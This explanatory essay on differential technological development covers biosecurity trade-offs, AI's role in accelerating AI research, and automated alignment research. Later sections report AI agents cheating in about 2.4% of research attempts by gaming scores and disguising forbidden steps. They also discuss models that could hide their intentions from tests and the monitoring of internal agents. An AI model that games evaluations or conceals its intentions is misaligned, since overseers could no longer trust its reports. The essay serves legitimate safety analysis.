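Funding a defence gains little time if companies would soon have developed it anyway, but the world still has the defence. More seriously, others may respond by speeding up the danger, which would make the world less safe. A rival might answer a missile shield by building more missiles, and published research on a defence may show attackers how to get round it.

Governments will find it hard to prevent this by agreement. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) argues that uncertainty and the distribution of resources between countries hinder robust cooperation on new technologies. Scientists may also reason that a harmful technology will arrive whatever they do, so their own country might as well have the benefits. *Differential technological development* illustrates this reasoning with Bostrom's joke about scientists who expect a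 device to destroy the world but are glad they got the grant to build it.

Sometimes the market helps the defence instead. Nielsen describes the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, which had three crashes in its first year. Other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft because passengers could see the danger and were the ones facing it. When harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across many people, customers are unlikely to pay for protection. Public money will probably change the order of discoveries most in those cases.

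### The cost of ignoring the benefits

IFP supports the basic idea but considers the original version incomplete because it focuses only on the risks of new technologies and neglects the enormous benefits of developing them sooner. Until recently in human history, half of all children died before adulthood, and scientific progress is a large part of why most now survive. Trefethen's list of medical technologies shows how many people could still die because of a delay. IFP also points out that today's problems may matter more than the new dangers people expect.

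The objection is slightly unfair to Bostrom, whose definition includes speeding up beneficial technologies in general. But he gives special priority to technologies that reduce hazards and offers no way to weigh a cure for malaria against a small increase in some other risk. The version by Sandbrink and colleagues is open to the same criticism, though they present it as one consideration among several.

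*Differential technological development* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's reason for putting safety first. If the world of 1800 had magically become the world of 1900, people would have had a much better century, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. Christiano expects progress to level off eventually. If he is right, reaching that level sooner would make only a modest difference to distant generations, while a disaster that ended humanity would prevent them from existing.

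How far this answers IFP depends on how many people the possible disaster would kill. Suppose that speeding up a medical field by a year would save 200,000 lives but raise the chance of a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. If the pandemic would kill 50 million people, the expected loss is 50,000 lives, and going faster is worthwhile. If it would kill all eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is eight million, before counting anyone who would have been born later. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that two people who agree about the science can still disagree about the right speed.

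### Speeding up the good or slowing down the bad

Bostrom's definition includes both speeding up and slowing down, but later writers usually emphasise speeding up. Forethought gives two reasons. First, most people welcome a useful technology arriving sooner, whereas slowing one down means opposing the people who have worked on it and those who would benefit from it. Second, speeding up is easier, because one group can make a breakthrough without anyone's permission, while a delay lasts only as long as everyone else holds back.

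Attempts to limit research often run into the second problem. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. According to Sandberg, private funders continued to support the work and several states began funding it, partly to keep it from moving overseas. The government also tried to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the software was too easy to copy.

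Bans can also slow legitimate research more than criminal activity because, as Sandberg notes, researchers and companies usually obey the law and criminals do not. Drug laws have greatly reduced scientific research on banned drugs without stopping people from making and using them. If a ban delays a danger by one year but delays research on the defence by two, people are exposed to the danger for a year longer.

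Still, slowing technologies down has worked better than you might expect from Forethought's argument. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that there could be 10, 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the end of 1964. IFP counts only two countries that developed nuclear weapons in those years, and four more since. Governments also agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision.

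All the bans Sandberg examined had gaps, but Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss imperfect bans. Door locks are useful even though they won't stop a determined burglar. A single supplier can also create a useful obstacle. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and Nielsen thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up.

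Delay can also give people time to work out what the defence should be, an advantage that Forethought's two reasons leave out. IFP thinks speeding up defences may be enough in cybersecurity, where the AI that finds a flaw can also help repair it quickly. For some biological dangers, IFP recommends restraint as well, because a pandemic could spread too fast for even a good defence to stop it.

The critics Buterin found most persuasive made a similar point about AI itself. They argued that AI might match humans within three years and far surpass them three years later, which may not leave time to build all the defences he wants. Buterin's first answer is to make people liable for harm, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. This would give hospitals and power companies a reason to secure their systems before an attack.

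If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies signed an approval every week. The approval would cover either all the chips or none, so no country could quietly exempt its own army. Buterin admits that both liability and the chip controls would only gain time, since five years from now a laptop will probably be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

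Forethought also accepts that slowing down dangerous AI should be part of the strategy, though it considers this less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective tools. In the earlier illustration, either bringing the defence forward by a year or delaying the danger by a year reduces the total risk to about 3.0%, and doing both reduces it to 2.0%. A science funder can usually pay only for bringing the defence forward. Withholding a grant isn't enough to delay the danger unless the funder controls something other laboratories can't easily replace.

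## Biology, where cures and weapons share methods

Some of the laboratory skills used to make a gene therapy would also help someone make a dangerous virus. Both involve growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and getting the cells to produce virus particles. If AI makes these skills easier to learn, it will help both people developing treatments and people who want to cause disease, though not necessarily equally.

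### What AI has made faster

So far AI has mostly sped up the work biologists do on computers. AlphaFold predicted the shapes of natural proteins, and newer models help biologists design proteins that don't exist in nature. *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins* (Vázquez Torres et al., 2025) describes small proteins designed to bind to toxins in snake venom. Some of them protected mice from a lethal dose. A treatment for people would still need trials of the usual length.

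Whole genomes are harder to design. King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used AI to write genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and don't harm people. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. At that rate, a team has to build and test about 19 designs for each one that works. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics.

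Research agents can also search nature for molecules worth studying. In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from a biology laboratory it set up that spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to the model Claude, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. An expert might need weeks or months for the same work. One agent found a string of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the genes for an enzyme and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, which biologists now use to edit genes.

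Anthropic calls the new system ART, and nobody yet knows what it does. The first experiments suggest that scientists may be able to program it like CRISPR, but outside experts had not reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them. People did all the experiments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic says Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the second protein.

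Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had studied these enzymes for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which summarises a New York Times report, says his group found the enzymes in 2022 and the RNA molecules linked to them more than a year before the announcement. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. He thinks Anthropic's finding matched his team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing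 ART.

Both accounts could be true. Mestre's group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Claude later used, so Claude could have reached a similar result without his drafts. An outside auditor with access to the training data could check whether it did.

Even if Claude worked alone, it may not have sped up the discovery by much. If the Copenhagen group would have published within a year, Claude brought the discovery forward by less than a year. Amodei also said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The search took less than a day, but finding out what ART does and whether it is useful could take years, as it did with CRISPR.

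### Which biology protects people

A funder can't divide all of biology into safe and dangerous work, but some subfields are fairly easy to place. Clean air is one of the most clearly protective. Filters and ventilation remove both natural and laboratory-made germs from a room, and engineers can improve this equipment without learning how to make a virus more dangerous. Detection is similar, because a laboratory can recognise unfamiliar viruses in sewage without altering them. Its staff may want to keep the exact list of what they look for private, since an attacker might learn from it.

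Broad vaccines, which would protect against a whole family of viruses instead of one strain, are mostly defensive. But to design them, researchers study how viruses escape the immune system, and some of those findings could interest an attacker.

The riskiest subfield is research that makes pathogens spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. Rozell's *Dangerous Science* (2020) opens with the best-known case, in which two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus in 2011 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters argued that the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, while critics feared an accident or deliberate misuse. An American advisory board first asked journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind in 2012, and the journals published both papers. The board stepped in only after the experiments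 were done, but a funder can weigh these benefits and risks before paying for them.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding such research in certain countries and to suspend it elsewhere until they had a new policy. The order doesn't cover work that private donors or other governments pay for.

Much of biology can't be classed as simply helpful or harmful. General knowledge of how proteins bind to one another can help someone block a toxin or design one. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes John von Neumann's warning that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought that even military secrecy keeps them apart for only about five years. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

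### A trial with 153 beginners

AI models now beat experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, but passing a test is different from teaching a beginner to do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured the teaching ability directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

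The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind doctors use in gene therapy. Together they served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

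Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, about six days sooner on average, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

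The participants' experience suggests some reasons AI didn't help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

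This trial doesn't show that AI can't help people make biological weapons. It couldn't rule out a substantial effect even from the models it tested, and newer models may be better at the things that held participants back. Wrong DNA sequences were a common problem in 2025. A year later, Anthropic reported that its agents had found an overlooked pattern among 200,000 genes. These are different tasks, but the later result is a reason not to assume that the 2025 weakness has lasted.

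The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer more easily, or groups with years to spend. On the other hand, participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, any of which could stop an attacker. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

AI companies have taken precautions without waiting for proof that their models help people make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4, a model that participants in the trial could use. The company could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. OpenAI took similar steps with ChatGPT agent that July. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, described several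 companies adding safeguards for this reason.

These precautions are consistent with the trial, which couldn't rule out that a model gives serious help. A company that can't rule it out either may reasonably add safeguards, but they don't measure how much a model helps. A trial like Hong's with current models and more participants would be one of the most useful things a funder could pay for in this field.

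### Weighing faster science against a more dangerous world

Clancy's trillion-dollar estimate of the value of progress left out the danger that science might create, but his 2023 model includes it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he was at first frustrated that people didn't take the benefits of science for granted.

Clancy's model compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. Clancy assumes that a year of science eventually raises everyone's income by 0.25% and average life expectancy by about 0.19 years. These benefits take about 74 years to reach the average person: 20 for a discovery to become a technology and 54 for the technology to spread around the world.

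Clancy imagines a "time of perils", starting around 2038, when small groups become able to engineer deadly viruses. Pausing science for a year also has an advantage, since it delays the start of this period by a year. The danger then lasts until something such as advanced AI changes the world so much that past trends are no longer a guide. He gives this a 2% chance of happening each year.

He introduces the calculation with a parent whose child is born just as the danger begins. Let d be the extra chance of dying from an engineered virus each year. One more year of danger puts two lifetimes at risk, because if the child dies young, the grandchild will never be born. The grandchild, however, gains 0.125% of a lifetime's welfare from higher income and 0.261% from longer life. The costs and benefits are equal when:

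2d = 0.125% + 0.261%

This gives a break-even risk of about 0.19% a year. Clancy's two full models give about 0.13% and 0.15%. For comparison, he estimates that Covid killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021.

To estimate the actual risk, Clancy uses a 2022 tournament in which specialists debated superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of 0.0021% a year, and those of 14 biosecurity specialists imply 0.0385%. The specialists' figure is equivalent to a Covid year as bad as 2021 every two and a half years, but it is less than a third of the break-even risk.

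Clancy compares the value of spending on science with that of giving money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his preferred model, if there is no time of perils, a dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good as a dollar given to that person. The multiple falls to 68 using the superforecasters' estimate of the risk and to 48 using the specialists'.

#### When extinction is possible

These figures leave out the possibility that an engineered virus ends civilisation. Including it makes the answer depend on how much the long-run future is worth, which Clancy measures in years of the present welfare of everyone alive.

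| Whose forecasts | Extra chance of extinction each year | Value of the future above which faster science does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000 to 91,000 years |
| Biosecurity specialists | 1 in 4,375 | 95 to 472 years |

The lower figure in each range comes from Clancy's preferred model. With the specialists' forecasts, that model implies a year of science is worth about eight days of the whole world's present welfare, after subtracting deaths from smaller pandemics. A 1-in-4,375 chance of losing a future worth 95 years of present welfare is also an expected loss of about eight days. If the future is worth 1,000 years, the expected loss rises to about 83 days, and stopping science would be better.

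Someone who gives less weight to distant welfare will reach a different answer. If incomes keep growing by 1% a year and the population stays constant, a person who discounts future welfare by 1.4% a year would value the future at about 95 years, compared with about 19,000 years at a discount of 0.05% a year.

Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting what others would say tended to expect less risk of extinction. The people most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of a natural catastrophe such as an asteroid impact, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. In an earlier study, specialists' middle estimates added up to 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one occurred.

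The superforecasters' record on AI gives some reason to doubt this preference. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported that the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI specialists had given 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Clancy expects AI to lower the barriers to engineering viruses, so people who underestimated AI may have underestimated this danger too, although forecasting AI's progress in mathematics isn't the same as forecasting pandemics.

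Clancy also thinks that, even if the specialists are right, there is a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, in which case stopping science would not delay the danger. He puts the chance that faster science would end the danger sooner at 50% too. Research has shifted toward new diseases before. American funding for infectious disease research rose sharply after AIDS appeared, and about 5% of new scientific papers were soon about Covid after it emerged. Multiplying the chances leaves about a 6% probability that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

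But a 6% chance can still outweigh the benefits of faster science if the loss is large enough. As a rough example, 6% of a 1-in-4,375 risk is about 1 in 70,000. If the future is worth 2,000 years of present welfare, the expected loss is about ten days of that welfare, roughly what a year of science is worth. This ignores the possibility that faster science prevents extinction, which would favour going faster. Clancy doesn't make a final calculation like this because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and reducing its dangers as separate goals, with separate programmes.

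A bigger limitation for a funder choosing between subfields is that the model treats science as a single activity. Science as a whole can be well worth speeding up even if some subfields are not. On the specialists' forecasts, the danger reduces the value of science by 21, from 69 to 48. If one subfield supplied 1% of the benefits and half of the danger, its benefits would be worth about 0.7 and its harm would be about 10, even without counting extinction. On the superforecasters' figures, its benefits and harm would be roughly equal.

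A new treatment takes decades to reach the average person, while a new virus could spread around the world in weeks. This suggests that a safer way to benefit from biology is to get existing vaccines and drugs to people sooner, which helps them without hastening new dangers.

### Speeding up the protective parts

#### Leaving dangerous data out

Developers can try to build models that perform well on most of biology but poorly on dangerous pathogens. The makers of Evo, the family of DNA models that King and colleagues used, trained it without data on viruses that infect people, other animals or plants. The models could still design viruses that infect bacteria.

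In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approach with language models by removing documents about dangerous biology before training. The models kept their other abilities and resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example by a search tool. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may be able to work out more of what is missing.

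Leaving data on human viruses out of a model's training makes the model less useful for designing vaccines against those viruses. One answer is to give a version trained with that data only to approved vaccine researchers.

#### Controlling who can use a model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, give approved biologists wider access and withdraw that access later. None of this works once someone has published the model for anyone to download. Clancy doubts that anyone can prevent access to open models that lack strong safeguards.

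Filters also block some legitimate work, and a student or a scientist in a poor country may find it harder to get approval than a professor at a famous university. The dispute over ART also shows that biologists who depend on a company's model may have to share unpublished ideas with a firm that now runs its own biology laboratory. After Anthropic's announcement, Mestre began winding down his projects with Claude and said he would switch to other models. Approval schemes would be easier to trust if an independent body ran them and outsiders could check what happens to users' data.

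The law has begun to require some of this from large developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists biological weapons as one of those risks. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Both laws use thresholds based on the computing power that went into a model, so a specialised DNA model can fall below them.

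#### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works whichever AI model a customer used, and it slows most legitimate research only a little. The trial by Hong and colleagues didn't test it, because participants got their materials from the laboratory's stock.

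AI can also make screening harder. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed the DNA for them. They then worked with the software's makers to improve it, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The remaining 3% matter, but the speed of the repair suggests that defenders can keep up if someone pays for regular testing.

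A larger weakness is that an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. A 2024 American framework required federally funded scientists to buy from companies that do, but it didn't cover other buyers. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025.

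#### Funding defences first

A funder can also pay for defences before speeding up the rest of biology, to shorten the period of exposure. Clancy's model gives a rough idea of how much defence would be enough. He assumes a 2% chance each year that the dangerous era ends, so it lasts about 50 years on average, and starting it a year sooner adds about 2% to the total extinction risk. To offset this, a programme that speeds up science by a year would have to cut the yearly risk by about 2% for the rest of the period. Clancy estimates that ordinary scientific progress might cut it by only 0.26%, so a funder can't count on it to supply the defence.

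Defensive research can create its own dangers. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. More money for research on dangerous pathogens usually means more people handling them. Air cleaning and sewage monitoring need far fewer people to handle dangerous pathogens, so a funder can expand them quickly while reviewing each pathogen project separately.

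## AI research and AI safety research

Most experiments in AI research are computer programs. A researcher changes how a model learns, then trains the model and measures the result, and an AI agent can carry out each of those steps. Small experiments can finish within an hour, although training a leading model takes much longer. By IFP's test and DeepMind's criteria, AI research should be about as easy to speed up as mathematics.

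A better AI model gives every other science a better tool and helps with the next round of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

When AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the pace of progress depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes AI research 1.5 times faster. The next generation would then take eight months and the one after that just over five. But if each generation also needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, because the easy improvements have already been made, each will still take 12 months.

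People can slow the loop too. Claude now writes so much of Anthropic's code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

AI research can outpace every other science even if no government chooses to speed it up, because companies invest heavily in better models to sell. A government that funds chemistry and leaves AI research to companies still accepts that AI will improve before everything else, including the means of controlling it.

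### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three figures that would help the public follow the field. The other two measure how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

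Here, AI "leads" a task when it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that this is level AL4 on the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic used, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

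Anthropic based its 26% figure on its own models' ratings of internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI assess work done by AI, and the lack of a standard method. Another company could get a different percentage from similar records.

The figure also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% were a share of research time and Claude did that share instantly, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since people still have to check its output.

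OpenAI chose a different milestone, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced in September that it had built one. People still direct the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. OpenAI wants to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

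### Whether the research has become faster

In August 2026 Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Three months later METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, published a figure that sounds higher, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

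Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year, measured against its rate before October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the change. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. If that estimate is right, the pace would have risen from 1 to about 1.2 without AI, instead of 1.9, so AI makes Anthropic's research about 1.6 times as fast. This is consistent with the company's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled its speed.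 But METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August report and judged that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, people using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff surveys for small samples and leading framing, and cited earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. The polls and the index could still both be roughly right, because under the bottleneck formula, making 41% of a company's research 12 times as fast and leaving the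 rest unchanged makes the whole 1.6 times as fast.

The index could overstate the acceleration, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

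Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. The lesson from the disowned MIT paper applies only in part, because METR, an outside group, did examine the data, although nobody else can repeat its analysis.

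The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of data from one company is limited evidence for such a strong claim, particularly when AI still mostly assists people instead of working alone. But forecasters have also been too cautious. Thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

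### The case for automating safety research first

AI safety research includes alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers). Forethought argues that if AI can do this research early enough relative to research that makes models more capable, safety methods might keep up with increasingly complex systems. A problem that people could never solve in time would then be solvable with enough computing power.

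In Anthropic's third measurement, which covered one week in July 2026, about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research went to safety. For research led by AI itself, the share was about 12%. Shifting enough computing power to raise the overall share to 12% would double the amount for safety while cutting the rest by only about 6%.

These figures are only a rough guide to effort. Some safety research depends more on people than on computers, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Globaia, a website that summarises the METR assessment, reports that Anthropic dropped a planned outside check of how it divides computing power. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose regularly measuring how far automation has gone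 and how it affects progress and oversight, including whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety.

People outside the companies can prepare for automation too. Forethought suggests collecting working notes and examples of good research for AI systems to learn from, and dividing safety research into self-contained tasks with clear inputs and outputs. It thinks that about 30% of the people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on useful AI applications of this kind.

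### An experiment on ten known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well AI can do one kind of alignment research. They asked AI agents to correct ten faults in small language models, including flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, stating known falsehoods under pressure, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

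For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the model, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that scored zero on one test scored zero overall. The agents could read one another's results.

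The agents reduced all ten faults. For every fault, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the gains held up in longer simulated conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents had only one test for improving their methods, the methods did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours on an idea for one of the faults. On all seven faults the researchers covered, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving new agents a human idea to start from made no difference. Five agents running for 6.4 hours cost about $128 in model fees, not counting the chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

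The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and better incentives, might also have done better. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI finds promising methods, and people refine them.

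A second trial came closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the agent had used the same kind of audit to improve the model, and the early version had already received some alignment training, so the trial doesn't show that 60 hours can replace a company's usual work.

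The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in a few they imitated the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The program that checked for cheating used Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that this model tends not to recognise.

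### Faults that nobody knows how to test for

The experiment worked because researchers already had tests for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues say the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automating such research can be dangerous because people may not notice the AI's mistakes.

An AI agent might claim that a new training method stops models from hiding their intentions. But a model that had learned to hide them better might pass the same tests as one that had nothing to hide. More computing power would produce more of these claims but wouldn't make them easier to judge. In this part of the field, a funder may do more good by paying people to devise better tests than by paying for more agents.

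Chen and colleagues also worry about faults that appear only after an AI system has worked for several days. Each experiment on such a fault takes days, whereas the experiments in their study took half an hour. Capabilities research often gets quicker feedback, so automation could widen the gap between capability and safety even if a company gave both the same resources.

Supervising the agents is already a large task. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Software screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked over 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system checked the records afterwards and passed only about 50 urgent cases a week to people.

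### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also makes AI more useful. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer and sells better. Understanding why a model makes mistakes can help engineers build a more capable one. If agents can improve alignment by running hundreds of small experiments, companies can use much the same software to improve capabilities.

Forethought recommends comparing the benefit of having an application earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued it and powerful AI therefore arrived later. For something like a negotiation tool, the gain in preparedness is probably tiny. Publicity about the tool might attract investment to AI, but building it would also draw talented people away from core AI research. Automated safety research needs a closer look, because its methods can spread.

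Suppose a tool for finding hidden faults would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points but bring very powerful AI forward by two months. If each lost month of preparation adds 0.1 points of risk, the tool lowers the total risk by 0.3 points, but if each month adds 0.3 points, the tool raises it by 0.1. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but a funder can look for safety projects that bring a large benefit and have little effect on capabilities. Tests for dangerous behaviour may be a good choice, although companies can also use them as targets for improving their models.

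Forethought also suggests supporting safer ways of building AI, such as favoring agents whose steps people can read over agents trained as a single opaque system. The effect could last, because later developers build on what already works. But this support could also speed up AI in general more than supporting a single application would, and a small funder would have to compete with companies that spend far more.

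### AI Forge

The American government is trying to speed up some of this research. In June 2026, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme that it runs with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*AI Forge*, 2026). The programme covers interpretability, control (keeping AI systems within limits that people set) and robustness against deliberate attacks.

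Universities will do the research, using computing power and models from the leading AI companies. DARPA planned for a nonprofit to run the forum that funds and guides the projects, starting in summer 2026. The programme's guide for research teams, also called *AI Forge*, lists 15 problems. These grew out of a January workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA and its partners will revise the list every six months.

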